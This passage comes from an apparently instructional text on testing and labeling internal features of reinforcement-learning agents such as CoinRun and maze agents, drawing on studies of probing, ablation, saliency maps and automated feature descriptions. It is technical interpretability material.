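The first control proved important when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the six properties in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. For two of the three, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property. The original method had to delete more than 700 directions for each of these two properties, and BERT's activation vectors have only 768 entries, so little information of any kind remained.

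Mean projection is a gentler method that deletes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation of examples with that label and the average of all other examples. Deleting information about detailed parts of speech this way took 45 directions and reduced accuracy to 65.39%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.85%. LEACE, a method with stronger mathematical guarantees, gave similar results. So BERT relies on parts of speech, though less than the original experiment suggested. An engineer studying a yes-or-no concept such as "end wall in view" needs to delete very few directions, so this kind of damage is less likely.

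Correlated features make the effect of deleting a direction harder to interpret. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that a probe puts some weight on other features even in a setup designed to favor the intended concept. If a probe for the CoinRun end wall also picked up the coin, deleting the probe's direction would remove some information about both, and a change in behavior would not show which one mattered. This is another reason to fit the probe on levels with moved coins.

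The engineer also needs to check that the deletion worked. By the standard in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024), a deletion is complete if a separate probe, trained only on unedited activations, assigns equal probability to every value of the property when run on the edited activations.

### When removal has little effect

If a clean deletion changes nothing, the agent may not use the information, or it may have another copy. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports such a result for a small network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes. Linear probes recovered facts such as broken Sudoku rules with about 90% accuracy, but deleting the probes' directions had no more effect than deleting random ones. The network clearly needed something in those activations, because removing one of its two internal states throughout the calculation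 cut the share of correct Sudoku cells by 19.3 percentage points. Deleting features from a sparse dictionary had more effect than deleting the probes' directions, but deleting the 50 top-ranked features had no more effect than deleting 50 random ones. Rodrigues and Kang think the computation is spread across many directions.

A probe can also combine features that the network uses with features that it does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in a language model that had been told to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They ranked the features of a sparse dictionary twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Deleting features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number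 of features flipped 6% when they ranked high only in alignment with the probe, and 1% when they were chosen at random.

The gap was smaller when the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. The shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features mattered most.

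### Blinding the CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the 2020 interpretability team tested reliance by editing the network's weights. If v is again the feature's direction and h the layer's activations, subtracting the part of h that lies along v gives

h′ = h − (v · h)v

For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, 0), the response v · h is 3 and h′ is (3.2, −2.4). The feature's response to h′ is 0, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. Multiplying by the matrix P = I − vvᵀ, where I leaves every vector as it is, does the same thing. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, replacing W with WP gives the same result as removing the feature from every input, since WPh = Wh′. This is called projecting the direction out of the weights, and it is a form of ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what changes. After this edit, the agent can play without anyone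 altering its activations at each step.

The team made one agent partly blind to buzzsaws and another partly blind to enemies moving left, then ran each on 10,000 levels. They also ran the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws. The table gives the percentage of levels each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
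|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Unedited, buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left other kinds of failure roughly unchanged. This is strong evidence that the agent relied on the feature and that the label was close to right. The other edit was a little less specific, because collisions with enemies moving right also rose. Enemies can turn around, which may explain some of that increase.

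But the edit caused only about 39% of the increase in failures that making buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure on more directions raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network must therefore have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. One candidate is a second direction in the same layer, which the team had labeled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

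Removing one feature can understate how much an agent relies on the matching environment factor, because other features may detect the same object. Judged by the edit alone, buzzsaws would seem less important than they were. If the backup detectors had been better, the edit might have had no visible effect, and an engineer might have wrongly dropped buzzsaws from the list. Hiding the object in the game avoids this problem because it cuts off every detector.

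Another option is a pilot whose design leaves less room for backups. The Go-playing agent in *Prism* (2026) assigns each board position to one of a set of discrete concepts before choosing a move. Removing a single concept, active in 15.4% of positions, cut its win rate against the program GnuGo from 100% to 51.8%. However, the concepts changed considerably when the grouping was repeated with different random seeds. The groupings scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 means they are identical and 0 means chance-level agreement. A proxy that is easy to see in one version might therefore be split among several concepts in another.

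### Adding a feature

An engineer can also add a feature where it does not belong and see whether the agent acts on it. Bush and colleagues tested their Sokoban agent this way on 200 levels they built with a short and a long path to the boxes. The agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's direction for "the agent will never step here" at the squares on the short path, and at the start of the long path they added the direction for stepping onto that square. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time.

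Random vectors of similar size succeeded 27.8% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between vectors, so a single random control would have been misleading. Redirecting a box instead of the agent worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors.

Robot policies can respond just as strongly. Ahmed and colleagues held single dictionary features at a high value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the arm moved as the feature's name predicted in 92–100% of steps, up from 0–25%. Random features held at the same strength did not steer the arm.

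These results are less helpful for finding proxies than they look. The features in both experiments represent what the agent is about to do, so changing them unsurprisingly changes its actions. A proxy such as the end wall is a fact about the surroundings, and Ahmed and colleagues did not use steering to check their features for such facts. Holding a feature at a high value for a whole episode is also unlike anything in normal operation. It shows that the feature can change the agent's actions, but the policy may depend on something else in ordinary situations.

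### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agents have two outputs, the actor (the policy) and the critic (the value function), and it matters which one an engineer studies. During training, the algorithm compares what happened with the critic's estimate and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. After training, the critic plays no part in choosing actions.

Langosco and colleagues tested the effects of the coin and the end of the level separately. They recorded the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The critic seemed to have learned to assign high value to reaching the wall.

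The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An agent guided by the critic's proxy should stop at the wall, or come back after passing through it. The agent kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through. The actor's proxy was therefore moving right, while the critic's was the wall. The wall clearly isn't the actor's goal, though the experiment doesn't rule out that it affects the actor in some smaller way.

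An engineer who examined only the critic would name the wrong factor. They would find a wall feature that raises the value estimate and conclude that the agent is heading for the wall. They might then vary the wall's height and texture, add similar walls in the middle of levels, and remove the end wall from some levels. But if the coin stayed at the far right, an agent that always ran right would still earn full reward, so these changes would not remove the actor's proxy. Moving the coin away from the right-hand end would make both proxies unreliable, but the engineer would have no reason to prefer that change to the others based on the critic alone.

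This mistake is easy to make because Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic share one convolutional network. A wall feature in the shared layers may mainly serve the critic, in which case the network uses it but the agent's behavior does not depend on it. The 2020 team also found most of its features through the value estimate, although the same attribution method works on the action outputs. Its buzzsaw result avoids the problem because the team counted collisions.

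Separate actor and critic networks make it clearer which features belong to the actor. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared shared and separate networks on Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. With separate networks, the critic's activations carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than the shared network's did, and the actor's carried 20% less. Examining a critic may therefore reveal many level-specific features that the actor doesn't have. The separate design also performed better than a shared network with four times as many parameters, so using it for a pilot need not make the agent worse, provided the final agent has the same design.

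The critic can still affect the actor during training. In the same experiments, the separate actor's activations carried 37% more information about future reward than a shared network's, although nobody had trained the actor to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the critic, which influences which actions training reinforces and therefore which situations the agent visits. A proxy that only the critic relies on now could therefore affect the actor later, so the engineer should test the actor again if training continues.

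### Evidence to gather before looking for a parameter

Before anyone searches the simulator's code for a matching parameter, the feature should meet five conditions:

1. The engineer can read it correctly on levels that played no part in finding it, and much better than the same kind of probe can from raw pixels.
2. Deleting it changes the agent's behavior more than deleting the same number of random directions does, over several random draws, and leaves unrelated skills mostly intact.
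3. Adding it where the object is absent changes behavior in the way the label predicts.
4. These tests measure the actor's choices or what happens in the game, such as collisions or the route taken, and not only the value estimate.
5. Some of the test levels separate the suspected proxy from the goal. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent without its wall feature might still run right and collect the coin, so its success rate would reveal nothing.

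If a feature fails the deletion test, the engineer still needs to hide the object it detects in the game before ruling out the factor behind it. If hiding the object changes the agent's behavior considerably, other features are probably detecting it too, and the factor is still a candidate for randomization.

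## How people mislabel features

A mislabeled feature can still pass every test of whether the agent relies on it, because deleting the feature changes the agent's behavior regardless of its label. But the developer uses the label to decide what to randomize.

A feature's label is a hypothesis about all inputs, based on only a few. The 2020 CoinRun study named each feature from a small selection of its dataset examples. The label "coin" is right if the feature is active wherever there is a coin, in any level the game could generate, and nowhere else. But the person choosing the label has seen only a handful of the inputs that activate the feature, all of them among those that activate it most strongly.

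### Four kinds of error

A label is too narrow if F includes inputs outside L. One CoinRun feature had buzzsaws in all its top examples, but a member of the 2020 team later pointed out that it was often active on platforms with no buzzsaw. This can easily happen if a feature responds with 10 to a platform and adds 1 for a buzzsaw. A platform with a buzzsaw then scores 11 and outranks every plain platform, so all the top examples show buzzsaws, although the buzzsaw contributes only an eleventh of the response. The team avoided the mistake by calling the feature "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Someone who looked only at the top examples would have labeled it "buzzsaw" and varied the buzzsaws, even though the layout of the platforms mattered at least as much.

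The same caution applies to a result from Langosco and colleagues. When they looked for features on levels with moved coins, coins appeared in the top examples of several features, sometimes together with buzzsaws or colored ground. The coin may have contributed very little to some of these features.

A label is too broad if L includes inputs that don't activate the feature. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a roaring-face feature that activates only when the image shows eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. The networks they studied mix information from the whole image, so the patch where a feature is most active often isn't what activates it. A developer who labeled the roaring-face feature "open mouth" would vary the mouth but not the rest of the face.

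Sometimes a label matches a feature on every frame in the pilot but fails on other frames, because the person naming the feature picked the wrong one of two correlated causes. For example, the CoinRun network's coin feature briefly responded to a background shape, because the label names the coin and not the pattern of pixels that usually comes with it. In another frame, the buzzsaw feature responded to the gray-blue character crouching against a mottled background, and the network's estimate of success fell from 94% to 85%. Both errors were too brief to affect how the agent played. Randomizing the background art and the objects' appearance could break these shortcuts, whereas a developer who trusted the labels would move the coins and buzzsaws around instead.

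Finally, F may consist of several unrelated sets that share one name. The 2020 team's version of CoinRun paints the character's speed into two small squares at the top left of the screen. The team's coin feature also responded strongly to one of these squares when it was white, which indicates that the character is running right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers can use position to separate the two. But if deleting this feature changed how the agent played, the cause could be the loss of information about either the coin or the speed. Anyone who trusted the label would conclude that the agent relies on the coin, as intended, and see no reason to randomize anything.

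### Explanations from saliency maps

Researchers often explain game-playing agents with saliency maps, which are heat maps of how much each part of the screen affects the network's output. One method blurs a small region and measures how much the output changes, and another hides one object at a time. A person then watches the highlighted areas as the agent plays and infers what the agent has learned.

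Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how often researchers test these inferences. Starting from 90 papers, they found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about agents. These papers made 46 claims, all of which treated the highlighted areas as what the agent focuses on, and 40 of which also explained its behavior. Only three claims (7%) came with further experimental evidence. Some would have been hard to test. One was that an agent that shoots at a diver has "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what experiment could show otherwise. Practice may have changed since the survey.

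Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations themselves. They rewrote each one to state what is highlighted, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behavior results. They then changed the game state directly in ToyBox, a version of some Atari games that allows this, and made new maps after each change.

The first explanation came from Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A gap through the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball reach the top rows. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which fits a popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. To test this, the experimenters shifted the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognized tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the highlight grew fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left too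 did not restore the original highlighting.

The label "tunnel" was too broad, because the response depended heavily on where the tunnel was. The experimenters measured saliency, not where the ball went, so the agent might still aim at some tunnels. The results suggest varying the horizontal position of the bricks, ball and paddle, whereas a developer who accepted the label would vary the tunnels' shape or how soon they appear.

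The second came from Amidar, in which the player has to cover a set of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often highlighted as strongly as the player's own character. The hypothesis was that the agent used the score as a guide to its route. The experimenters changed the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200, equally often.
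- They froze it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes to the score display changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, but the display stayed about as salient as before. For the saliency method that hides objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27 across the four changes. The agent does seem to depend on the display, so the saliency map correctly highlighted it, but the map could not show what the agent used it for. Atrey and colleagues suggest that the agent might associate a rising score with reward, or that it might use the score to look up its next move, since Amidar plays out the same way every time. If the agent does look up its moves, scrambling the score might only lead it to choose them by another cue, such as the enemies'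 positions, so the factor to randomize would be the course of the game.

In the third case, the pattern was barely present. Enemies near the player seemed to have higher saliency, which suggested that the agent had learned to notice nearby enemies and avoid them. In 1,000 recorded frames, the method that hides objects showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. The blurring method showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, with no consistent direction. A developer who believed the explanation would have spent training time on varying how close the enemies start.

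### Color, shape and color channels

The maze agent from Langosco and colleagues learned to reach a yellow line and then chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for color over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) gives a different explanation, based on training more than 1,000 agents.

They first noticed that shrinking the screen image for the agent made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. To remove this difference, they redrew the objects in pure colors and used small five-by-five mazes. This also cut the training time from 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes, so they could train 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and its training levels.

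Most of these agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. But when the line was green, many chose the line, as if they now favored shape.

The way the agent receives colors explains this. A screen image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one. On a black background, an agent that used only the green grid could not tell a green line from a yellow one, and could not see a red line at all. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it would see both and go for the line, which looks like a preference for shape. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it would see only the gem and go for it, which looks like a preference for color. An agent that used only the red grid would do the opposite in each test.

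Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line indicates which grid it mainly uses. That choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line. They had expected a closer fit, and some agents remain unexplained. For example, one preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. Agents in more complex environments might develop real preferences for color or shape, but "prefers color" and "prefers shape" were both poor labels for much of what these agents did.

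Suppose the developer wants an agent that seeks yellow objects and concludes from the green-line test that the agent relies on shape. The developer would then vary the shape of the goal. An agent that used only the green grid could still find the goal, and could still mistake green objects for yellow ones. To prevent this, the developer would need to add green and red objects that earn no reward, so that neither grid alone is enough to identify the goal.

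The choice of grid varied with the seed, so a pilot agent could use one grid and the final agent the other. A label from one pilot is therefore also a guess about agents not yet trained. Training several pilots with different seeds would show which proxies recur.

### How well people predict a feature's response

Someone who understands a feature should be able to predict how it will respond to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people on this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using a network that classifies photographs. Participants saw reference images for one channel and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With synthetic images from gradient-based visualization, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With dataset examples, they were right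 92% of the time and answered faster and more confidently. Participants who had worked with such networks did no better than those who had not.

These figures are for the easiest case, because the two photographs came from the extremes of the channel's range. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. On extreme images, people who saw dataset examples were right about 80% of the time. For two of the networks, the researchers then kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic images it was close to chance. Activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so the extreme images were not a distinct group. Units that people understood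 well at the extremes were not reliably understandable at lower activations.

Labeling a feature from the frames that activate it most strongly is a problem for a developer because an agent spends most of its time on ordinary frames, and the feature may influence behavior mostly when its activation is moderate.

Predicting the effect of a change is closer still to what a developer needs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and asked which copy activated a unit more. People with no reference images got 60% right, probably because some squares obviously hid the main object. People given synthetic images got 67% right, and those given dataset examples did about as well. Supporters of synthetic images had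 expected them to work better than dataset examples, because dog eyes and dog faces nearly always appear together in photographs, while an optimizer could in principle draw only the part that activates the unit.

Examples with low activation help more. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) gave a language model different kinds of evidence about 1,000 sparse-dictionary features per setting and asked it which of two similar images activated the feature more. They also tried images made by strengthening or weakening the feature and decoding the result. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one of the two image networks studied.

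| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Birds (CUB) | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and edited images | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

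The same model wrote the descriptions from the top examples, and they were less useful than the examples themselves, so putting a feature into words loses information. Adding low-activation examples helped in every column. The edited images helped less and sometimes hurt on ImageNet, but they can separate features that top examples cannot. For example, Gu and colleagues show two features that respond to nearly the same regions of the same images, but one tracks whether a pattern is present and the other tracks how dense it is. A model made these predictions, so the results may not apply exactly to people.

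In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared the standard quality measures for sparse autoencoders with a prediction-based score that they had validated in a user study. The standard measures did not correlate with that score or with one another. A developer therefore can't rely on them to identify which feature labels to trust, and for now has to test labels one at a time.

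### Pictures that mislead

People can mislabel a feature even when all its visualizations seem to suggest the same label. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built a network with a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a donut when visualized. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, so that the unit copies a feather detector on photographs and a donut detector on synthetic images. They could make the visualizations show anything, including the Mona Lisa. Replacing every visualization in the last layer reduced the network's accuracy on photographs only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

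A developer has no reason to deceive themselves in this way, but the researchers found a related problem in an ordinary network. They compared the activity caused by visualizations of each object class with the activity caused by real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for photographs of a class differed about as much from the activity for that class's visualization as from the activity for photographs of other classes. The network processes the visualization and the photographs largely differently even though it reaches the same output, so the visualization is weak evidence about how the network handles real input.

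They also prove a limit on what extreme images can show. Let f(x) be a feature's response to image x, with highest value f_max and lowest value f_min. Someone who guesses the midpoint for every image is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

For neural networks in general, knowing which images produce the two extremes cannot guarantee anything better, because another network always exists that has the same extremes but differs enough elsewhere to make any rule based on them fail. This is a worst case. People in the experiments above beat chance, so real features must be more regular, but that regularity comes from facts about the network that the pictures don't show.

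Labels based on dataset examples can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these datasets would have led to a confident label that was wrong for the other two.

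Across four collections of text, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per BERT neuron. When shown the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of sets, compared with 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. But they also both found one in 82% of sets made from the sentences farthest along a random direction. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

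The small networks in game-playing agents may not behave the same way, but this is easy to check. An engineer can mix a few random directions in with the features to be named, without telling the person who names them, and count how many of the random directions get confident labels. The engineer can also collect top examples from a second set of levels, where the coin moves. Frames from levels where the coin never moves are a narrow collection, like the Quora questions, so if a feature's label changes when the coin moves, the original label was wrong.

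### Labels as hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps and labels can reply that a wrong hypothesis can still be useful, as long as someone tests it. Atrey and colleagues largely agree, and recommend using the maps to explore an agent but not to explain it. Geirhos and colleagues give the same advice about synthetic images.

The few claims in the survey that were tested support this. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from visualizations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was memorizing positions, so they put an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and made its usual moves. Rupprecht and colleagues noticed that images generated for a Seaquest agent often showed a nearly empty oxygen meter, whichever action the image was meant to favor. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface for air, and when they watched it play, suffocation was the main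 cause of death. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) also used saliency methods to find failures in learned rewards, but reported that these methods often respond to irrelevant changes.

The reply is right about what labels are good for, as long as the developer tests them on the frozen pilot before paying for the full training run.

But testing hypotheses only helps if the true one is among them. A heat map of the maze agent would probably highlight the goal object whichever color grid the agent used, so it wouldn't show that the grid mattered. Ramanauskas and Şimşek discovered that it did by offering the agents lines in other colors and noticing that a preference for color or shape couldn't explain their choices. Trying many altered levels can therefore suggest explanations that pictures like heat maps would not.

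A developer can make a label easier to refute by listing everything else that the top examples have in common. For "end wall" in CoinRun, the list might include a tall vertical edge, the coin beside it and a position near the right of the screen. The developer then needs frames in which each item appears without the others and nothing else changes, because a fat-hand intervention, which changes several things at once, would bring the ambiguity back. Some frames should activate the feature only moderately, because people's understanding broke down at moderate activations in the experiments with photographs.

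## Feature descriptions written by machines

A sparse dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by watching video clips of each one. A language model can write the labels instead, and a second model can check each label on inputs that the first was not given. Most of this research is on networks that process text or photographs, so the results may not carry over to agents.

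### How a machine writes and scores a description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard method at OpenAI. They had GPT-4 describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers run the network on a large collection of text and record how strongly the feature responds to each token, which is a word or part of a word.
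2. They show a language model, the explainer, some passages in which the feature is active. It writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
3. They give the description and some other passages to a scorer, which may be the same model. It predicts the activation at each token without seeing the real values.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the score. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

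Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed cheaper scores in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection, the scorer only predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it gets passages with some tokens marked and predicts whether the feature is active on those tokens. The researchers estimated that scoring 100,000 features with an open model would cost about $600 by detection and $3,600 by the cheaper form of the original method. When people rated 81 of the descriptions, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with the original score and 0.59 with detection.

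Detection-style scores are still in use. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model described 100 neurons and used each description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The language model's accuracy was 86.6% for a network designed to keep few neurons active at once, 66.7% for an ordinary network of the same width, and 56.5% for a small ordinary network.

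### A bad description with a good score

A high detection score can hide a serious error, as an invented example shows. Suppose an explainer looks at the top examples of a CoinRun feature, sees a buzzsaw in every one, and writes "buzzsaw". The engineer has 100,000 recorded image patches, which divide as follows:

| | Buzzsaw in patch | No buzzsaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
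| Feature silent | 50 | 98,950 | 99,000 |
| Total | 250 | 99,750 | 100,000 |

The description's precision is the share of active patches that contain a buzzsaw, 200 / 1,000 = 20%, so the feature is responding to something else in the other 80%. Its recall is the share of buzzsaw patches that activate the feature, 200 / 250 = 80%.

The detection score depends on which active patches the scorer receives. If it receives the ten top examples and ten random silent patches, it will label nearly all of them correctly and score close to 100%. If the ten active patches are instead drawn at random from the full 1,000, it will label about 20% of them and nearly all the silent ones correctly, for a score of about 60%. F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), is 0.32 here however the engineer samples the patches for detection.

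Descriptions that are too broad can also escape notice. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "2000 and 2001". The original method scored descriptions on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. The number 2001 is so rare in ordinary text that it would probably not appear in any of the random passages, so the wrong half of the description would go untested.

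Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scoring measures penalize labels that are too narrow or too broad. They started with correct labels and either removed half of the inputs that fit the label or added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including F1 and correlation computed on ordinary random samples. Correlation computed on half top-activating and half random examples failed, as did two measures similar to detection scoring. The failures occurred mostly on rarely active features, which make up most of a sparse dictionary.

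Showing the explainer a wider range of examples helps somewhat. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the top-activating examples were concise and specific but did badly on weaker activations. Descriptions based on the whole range of activations covered more cases, but some were too vague to be useful. For a pilot agent, the engineer should at least score descriptions on the whole range.

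### How the descriptions hold up

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8 (the top 0.6%). On average, 64% of the test sentences that fit a description activated the neuron, and 50% of the sentences that activated the neuron fit the description. They call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The average F1 was 0.56. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1).

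They also tested whether the neurons did what the descriptions implied. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but replaced some neurons' activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had far more effect, so the layer contained useful neurons, but the descriptions were a poor guide to finding them.

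Descriptions of sparse dictionary features score higher than descriptions of neurons, but a high score doesn't show that the network learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on language models and on copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. Features from the random copies tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and fixed part of the dictionary at random values. The descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained dictionary.

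The result may be different for games. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess networks in which dictionaries recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in board games need not be rare in the way most words are. To check a particular pilot, an engineer can run the same pipeline on an untrained copy. If the copy's features score as well as the pilot's, the scores are not evidence of anything the pilot learned.

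A score for a single feature is also unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of dictionary did. For one model, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, but the ten highest-scoring features from one random draw overlapped with the top ten from another about as much as chance would predict. An engineer who describes thousands of features and investigates the ten with the best scores would therefore be choosing largely by luck.

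Detection was the most stable score and fuzzing was unreliable throughout, although fuzzing scores had matched human judgments most closely in the study by Paulo and colleagues. A score can match human judgments across many features and still be too noisy to assess a single feature. It would be better to use the scores as a rough filter and then test each remaining feature on many more frames.

### Describing what a feature does

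Descriptions based on the text that activates a feature leave out the feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly in sentences about business competition. Strengthening it made the language model write about war. Together, these observations suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to guess from either one alone.

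A feature's effects on the model's output can be described in two ways. The first calculates from the network's last layer of weights which tokens the feature favors. The second holds the feature at a high value while the model processes random text and records which tokens become more likely. In both cases, an explainer model turns the list of tokens into a description.

The researchers then tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, the researchers generated text while strengthening the feature, then did the same for each of two random features, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description. Descriptions based on top examples did better on the input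 test and descriptions based on effects did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two methods usually worked best on both tests. For one family of dictionaries, the combination scored 6 to 10 percentage points higher than the best single method.

A feature can be easier to describe by its effects than by its inputs. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made a model write words about reputation but whose inputs had no simple description. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly clearer effects. An engineer who discards every feature with a poor input-based score could lose some that strongly affect behavior.

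A feature's effects matter more than its top examples for choosing what to randomize, because only features that the agent relies on are worth pursuing. Suppose two CoinRun features respond to the end wall. Strengthening the first only raises the critic's estimate, while strengthening the second makes the agent jump. A description based on top examples would be "end wall" for both, but only the second feature would be a reason to consider varying something about the wall.

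The method is easy to adapt to an agent. Instead of listing tokens, the engineer records how much each action's probability changes, over many frames, when the feature is strengthened or removed. But a platform-game character has only a few actions, so they distinguish features less well than a language model's tens of thousands of tokens. "Makes the agent jump" could describe features for buzzsaws, gaps or walls. The effect helps the engineer decide which features to follow up, but they still need the inputs to work out which part of the environment is involved.

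### Agents that run their own experiments

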